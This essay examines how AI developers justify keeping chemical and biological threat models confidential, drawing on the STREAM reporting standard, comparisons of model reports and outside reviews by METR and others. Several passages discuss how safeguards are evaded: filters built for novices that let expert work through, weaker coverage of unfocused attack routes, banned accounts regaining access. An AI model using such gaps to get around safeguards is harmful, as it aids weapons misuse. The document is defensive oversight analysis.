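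The older, February version of CB-2 fits these users better than the present one. A state-funded virology group is an expert-backed team, and Anthropic's investigators tried to determine whether Claude had significantly helped it. If any of this work served a weapons programme, the February wording would have described the danger more accurately. The cases are therefore a reason to keep a threshold for significant help to experts alongside the one for substitution.

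The toxin and venom cases also show a disadvantage of building safeguards around a precise threat model. Anthropic says the filters let this work through by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. Experts working on new compounds fall outside that description. Broader filters would have caught more of the work but also blocked much of the research that leads to new medicines. The venom project's stated aim, for example, was to develop painkillers and antidepressants.

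A better description of the attacker would not have settled the question of intent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Some scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from regions where it is not offered, which the company could establish without knowing what the scientists intended.

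Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the findings before publication. As quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, she saw real-world support for the concern that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. Anthropic makes a narrower claim, which fits the evidence better, that state actors of concern are evading its controls for research with both peaceful and harmful uses. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

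Anthropic concludes that it should offer its strongest biology capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. It would then not have to guess a scientist's motives from a conversation, but the checks would have to withstand determined evasion. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days.

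## Confidential threat models and what can be published

Critics mostly work from system cards and published policies. Developers can reply that these are only summaries, and that each label is based on a detailed threat model that the company keeps private because attackers could use it.

Developers do seem to have such documents. Anthropic has the threat analysis behind the Opus 4 planning trial, OpenAI has its list of critical steps, and Google has detailed threat models for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. None of the three companies has published them.

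### The argument for secrecy

The argument for confidentiality is strongest for the details that critics most want to see. A full threat model identifies the weapon, the order of the steps and the step at which most attackers fail. Someone planning an attack would learn from it which routes specialists consider workable and which problems to solve first.

Publishing test results for each step could make this worse. Suppose a developer reported that a model scored 90% on questions about one step and 20% on questions about the next. An attacker would then know to trust the model for the first step and look for a human adviser for the second.

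A published threat model could also help people get around safeguards, because developers design their filters to block the attacks they consider most likely. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) admits that the company's protection is weaker against approaches to CBRN weapons that it has not focused on. If Anthropic listed the approaches it had focused on, readers could work out which others are less protected.

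Publishing too much is also a worse error than withholding too much, because a company can release withheld details later but cannot retract published ones. Developers use the same reasoning when they put safeguards on a model that may turn out to be harmless.

These are good reasons to withhold particular facts about weapons and safeguards, but they don't obviously apply to an attacker's level of education or the maximum score on a test.

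### What Anthropic redacts

The safeguards report is a redacted version of an internal document. Anthropic gives three examples of the sensitive content that it left out:

- "proprietary company information";
- "information that could enable threat actors";
- "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement".

Only the second of these reasons concerns public safety, while the first is commercial. The third could cover almost any threat model, since developers revise them constantly, and a company can publish a preliminary analysis if it labels it as preliminary. The notice applies to the whole document, so readers cannot tell which reason explains a particular gap.

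The public summary of the threat model is short, and Anthropic writes that it is "not a full characterization, explanation and/or defense". The summary describes people with basic scientific training who need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It does not specify the type of weapon, how much money the attackers have or whether they have a laboratory.

Anthropic marked each redaction in its February 2026 *Risk Report*. In the chapter on known weapons, five footnotes and one missing section give "public safety considerations" as the reason. The topics of the footnotes include how Anthropic vets users who are exempt from its filters, how it searches for leaked access keys, and what it knows about successful attempts to bypass the filters. This information would help someone trying to misuse the model, so the reason is credible.

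Anthropic gave no reason for removing two other items in the same chapter: a change to its safeguards and one of eight ways an attacker might get help from a model. It also removed an appendix without explanation. It did not cite commercial secrecy in either of its chapters on chemical and biological weapons.

The passages that describe the attackers have no redaction marks, but Anthropic may still have a fuller description, because a summary written for the public would not need redacting. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic said that it had not yet developed detailed threat models, so confidentiality cannot explain the lack of detail there.

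Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with the risk of AI models sabotaging the company's work, had set out a clearer rule for commercial information. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive text only where the public benefit did not justify publishing it. The company made that judgement itself, but it showed all the redacted text to METR and to an internal review team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate.

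### A standard that allows for secrets

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It builds on a checklist from Luca Righetti's criticism of OpenAI's tests, and Righetti is one of its eight authors. The group consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria, and a reader grades each one as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The criteria apply to sets of test questions and similar automated tests, not to trials with human participants. They measure only how well a developer reports a test, so a clear report of a bad test can satisfy all 28.

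Three criteria concern the link between a test and a threat:

| Criterion | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The type of actor, the form of misuse and the AI capability of concern | Which threat model each test informs, why the test suits it, and any major limitations |
| Thresholds | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would count, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
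| Example question | One question with a sample answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the example is typical of the test |

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model answer for each criterion. In the first, a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree tries to make one of the agents that the US government considers most dangerous. The group's main obstacle is laboratory technique. The description doesn't say whether the group has a laboratory, but it is more specific than most of the thresholds that developers publish, and its few lines contain nothing that an attacker could use.

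In the sample answer on thresholds, the developer registers a pass mark of 60% with an outside body before testing. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, and means more tests are needed. Under a rule like this, OpenAI would have had to state in its report on o1-preview which scores counted as failure.

McCaslin and colleagues accept the main argument for secrecy and agree that developers should not publish detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon or completing a critical part of an attack, or little-known details about specific pathogens. They also changed or removed criteria that biosecurity experts, outside testers and people familiar with companies' testing considered too sensitive.

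A developer that withholds such details can still get full credit under STREAM if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. Developers can do the same with details that STREAM doesn't list as sensitive. Someone outside the company will then have read the full threat model, even if the public never does.

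The model answer for the third criterion is a question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and all methods redacted. Readers can still see what the question requires, how many steps the redacted answer contained, and that the question was about average in difficulty for the test. This is practical, because OpenAI had already published partly redacted questions in 2024.

Anthropic also showed that it can publish this kind of detail. It ran a public challenge in which people tried to get past its filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. In the safeguards report, it printed one of the questions and described the kinds of detail that earned points. For all eight, it gave the pass mark and the average score of a model without safeguards. In the same month, it published the results of the Opus 4 planning trial without the range of possible scores.

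### What the companies promise to publish

McCaslin and colleagues quote two commitments that show how much developers leave to their own judgement. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category, its reasons for releasing a model and any other decisive information about the model. This commitment did not mention the threat model, although readers can hardly follow the reasons for a release without one. Anthropic promised to publish key information about its tests and releases, but not "sensitive details".

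In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues cite guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and write that developers must consider whether publishing the details of a test could help someone misuse AI. They add an outside check on what the company withholds. They give past cases in other industries as a reason for caution, including Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars, but they do not accuse AI developers of anything similar.

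### Three reports compared

Two months later, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard and were among the most detailed of the time. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the reporting separately, then settled their differences with the third. They also sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

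Of the 23 criteria in their tally, at least one report fully satisfied eight and partially satisfied another eight. No report satisfied the remaining seven. The table shows the main differences they describe.

| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a test question | No | No | No |
| Full account of how testers got the best performance from the model | No | No | No |
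| Specific results that would have led to a different conclusion | No | No | No |
| Human expert score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Criteria at least partially satisfied for a single test | 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, 8 of 22 for long-form questions | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |

When one developer publishes a detail and another leaves it out, it's hard to believe that the detail is too dangerous to publish. Confidence intervals don't help anyone make a weapon, and the expert scores that Google left out were already in published papers. Reed and colleagues added those scores to Google's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so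 readers of its report could see that the model had improved but not that it was roughly as good as an expert. The comparison with experts is imperfect for the virology test because the experts took a harder version.

STREAM counts only what appears in the report itself, so some of the low grades are for leaving out information that developers or test makers had published elsewhere. Much of the missing information was therefore never confidential.

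The o3 report shows that an unexplained choice of method can change how models compare. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio used its recommended version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, but a reader of the report would still have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

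Confidentiality is a more plausible reason for omitting the three details that no report gave. An example question might reveal something dangerous or end up in the training data of later models. A full account of the testing methods might help attackers or competitors. But Reed and colleagues suggest a way around each problem. Developers can redact the example, and a single question reveals far less about a test than the whole set would. They can also show their methods to an outsider, who would publicly confirm that the testing was sound.

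For the 33 private questions about biological weapons in the Opus 4 report, Anthropic described the subject but not what a good answer required. A score of 17 out of 33 could therefore measure recall of facts or the ability to plan and solve problems. The ability to plan and solve problems would be much more useful to an attacker, and an example would help readers tell which ability the questions test.

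The need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for the third omission, which is not saying what results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they combined into a decision. OpenAI used indicative thresholds but kept them internal. Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only that it state in advance which results would point to a higher risk, and it could still revise its judgment later.

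The comparison covers three reports from a few months of 2025, and the researchers had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. It also leaves out human trials, including the one with the missing score range, and missing details can matter more in reports on such trials. Ho and Berg point out that readers can often look at sample questions from published question sets, but for other kinds of test they have too little information to know what a score means.

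### When an outsider reads the rest

STREAM's solution works only if outsiders can read the confidential material and criticise it in public. METR did this in May 2026 with the automated research chapter of Anthropic's February *Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It gave METR non-public material to check the argument.

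METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had few respondents, only broad answer options and poorly framed questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the argument overlooked how much AI might speed up AI research before fully automating it.

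METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Without this evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR therefore accepted the conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, much as Ryan Greenblatt had done with Opus 4.5 and state weapons programmes.

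Anthropic planned to revise the chapter in response. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes the expected changes into account but still finds the support for the conclusion inadequate.

Readers of a published summary could hardly have noticed the miscounted answer. METR could explain its objections in enough detail for readers to judge them, without publishing the confidential material. An outside reviewer of a threat model for biological weapons could likewise say, without naming the pathogen, that the tests missed an important step or that the pass mark had no clear basis.

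A reviewer's positive verdict is informative because the reviewer could have given a negative one. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all safety reports are well supported and that a reviewer approves 95% of those. If the reviewer also approves 90% of the poorly supported ones, approval raises the chance that a report is well supported from 50% to 51%. If the reviewer approves 30% of the poorly supported ones, approval raises it to 76%. Because METR was willing to object in public, its approval of other reports is stronger evidence that they are well supported.

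### Outside review of weapons risk

*Review of the CB risk determination*, the outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, describes how such a review could work for chemical and biological weapons. A third party would see all the non-public data behind the company's decision, get answers to follow-up questions, and then publish its own conclusions about the risk.

The reviewers cite a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic *Risk Report* as a description of this approach, and they wanted a similar assessment of Mythos 5.1. They do not discuss SecureBio's findings, so the citation is not evidence of whether SecureBio considered Anthropic's unpublished threat model adequate.

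SecureBio has the expertise to review Anthropic's threat model for known weapons, but it would partly be judging its own advice. Anthropic developed that threat model in consultation with SecureBio and Deloitte, and SecureBio also wrote or helped write several of the tests that Anthropic uses. A second reviewer with no role in the original work would help. According to Webull, Anthropic's updated policy allows several reviewers to share the work of examining an unredacted report.

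Reviewers also depend on what the company knows about itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August *Risk Report*. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against weapons-related answers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out even a novice attacker.

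In February, while this gap was still open, Anthropic listed the users who could work without the filters: employees of a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, US government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. The list did not include the contractors because Anthropic hadn't considered those platforms a source of risk. An outsider who read every redacted line of the February report would probably not have learned about them. To find such a gap, a reviewer would have to question staff or inspect the systems as well as read the company's account.

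Anthropic later searched the contractors' conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The Next Web also reports that the discovery led Anthropic to think it more likely that similar problems remain undiscovered.

### Who can require a review

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers its own report "significantly redacted", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. GovAI describes the first condition as a very high bar. If Anthropic removed a small but crucial part of a threat model, this rule would not require it to seek a review.

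On 29 April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an outside review of a *Risk Report* under version 3.2 of its policy. The Trust can also approve the reviewers and has a right to regular briefings. This partly answers the worry that a company could choose a sympathetic reviewer, since Anthropic can no longer choose reviewers alone.

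The Trust did not request a review of the August report, as The Next Web and thezvi note. It may have been satisfied with what it heard in the briefings, but outsiders cannot tell. thezvi thinks the Trust should at least ask for a review next time. Anthropic can also invite outside reviewers without such a request, as it did with METR, but then the company decides which chapters they examine.

thezvi thought well of the August report on the whole, provided that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". His condition points to a limit of rules about redaction. Anthropic's updated policy requires it to disclose any redactions in its public reports, Webull writes. This tells readers that something is missing and gives reviewers a place to look. But the rule doesn't apply to information that the company never included in the draft, such as the range of scores in a trial.

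Anthropic also gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it whether the draft of the August report omitted or redacted too much. One criticism in the model's review, The Next Web reports, was that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A Claude model's assessment of Claude models is not independent, but Anthropic's response suggests that the company had redacted more than it needed to.

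### What secrecy can justify

A developer can publish more than a label without publishing its whole threat model. The case for secrecy is stronger for some details than for others, and the developer could publish something useful in place of most of the sensitive ones.

| Detail | What an attacker might gain from it | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, methods and the steps at which attackers usually fail | Potentially a great deal | The class of weapon, and an outsider's statement that the tests cover the important steps |
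| Full sets of test questions | Potentially a great deal | One redacted example and its difficulty |
| How filters detect misuse, and where they are weak | A great deal until the developer fixes the weakness | Results of attempts to bypass the filters, and details of weaknesses after fixing them |
| Prompts and software used to get the model's best performance | Something, and competitors might gain more | The time, computing budget and kinds of tools available to the model |
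| The attacker's training, money and equipment | Very little | The full description |
| Number of participants, range of scores, pass mark and meaning of the error margin | Almost nothing | The figures themselves |

Anthropic did not state the highest possible score in the Opus 4 trial or explain what "±" meant. It could have done both in two sentences without revealing anything about weapons, which makes this the clearest case of an omission that secrecy cannot justify.

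Whether to publish the type of actor is a slightly harder question. A developer that says it designed its safeguards to stop novices also tells experts that the safeguards may not stop them. The scientists who used Claude to design toxins had benefited from this kind of gap. But Anthropic described the gap when it published those cases, so it evidently did not consider the information too dangerous to release. Amazon's researchers published the budget of their hypothetical attacker and the minimum number of casualties. Attackers already know their own training and budget, so they learn little from finding out that a test assumed something similar.

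Details that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A report that gave the class of weapon, the main obstacle and the model's score at each step could come close to the guide for attackers that developers fear. In that case, the developer could publish the description of the attacker and the overall result, and let an outsider check the results for each step. Readers could still tell whether the score applied to a novice or a trained biologist.

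Commercial interests justify less secrecy than public safety does. A company has some reason to protect the prompts and software it uses in testing, because competitors could copy them. Competitors would gain very little from knowing how many people took part in a trial or what score counted as a pass. A company that withholds some details for public safety and others for commercial reasons should say which are which, because readers may reasonably accept much more secrecy for the sake of safety.

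Some developers may still worry that publishing a pass mark would reveal too much about how they judge danger. They could deposit the mark with an outside body before testing, as in the STREAM example, and ask that body to confirm afterwards that the mark had not changed. With that confirmation, METR would not have had to take OpenAI's word for the undisclosed thresholds in its gpt-oss review.
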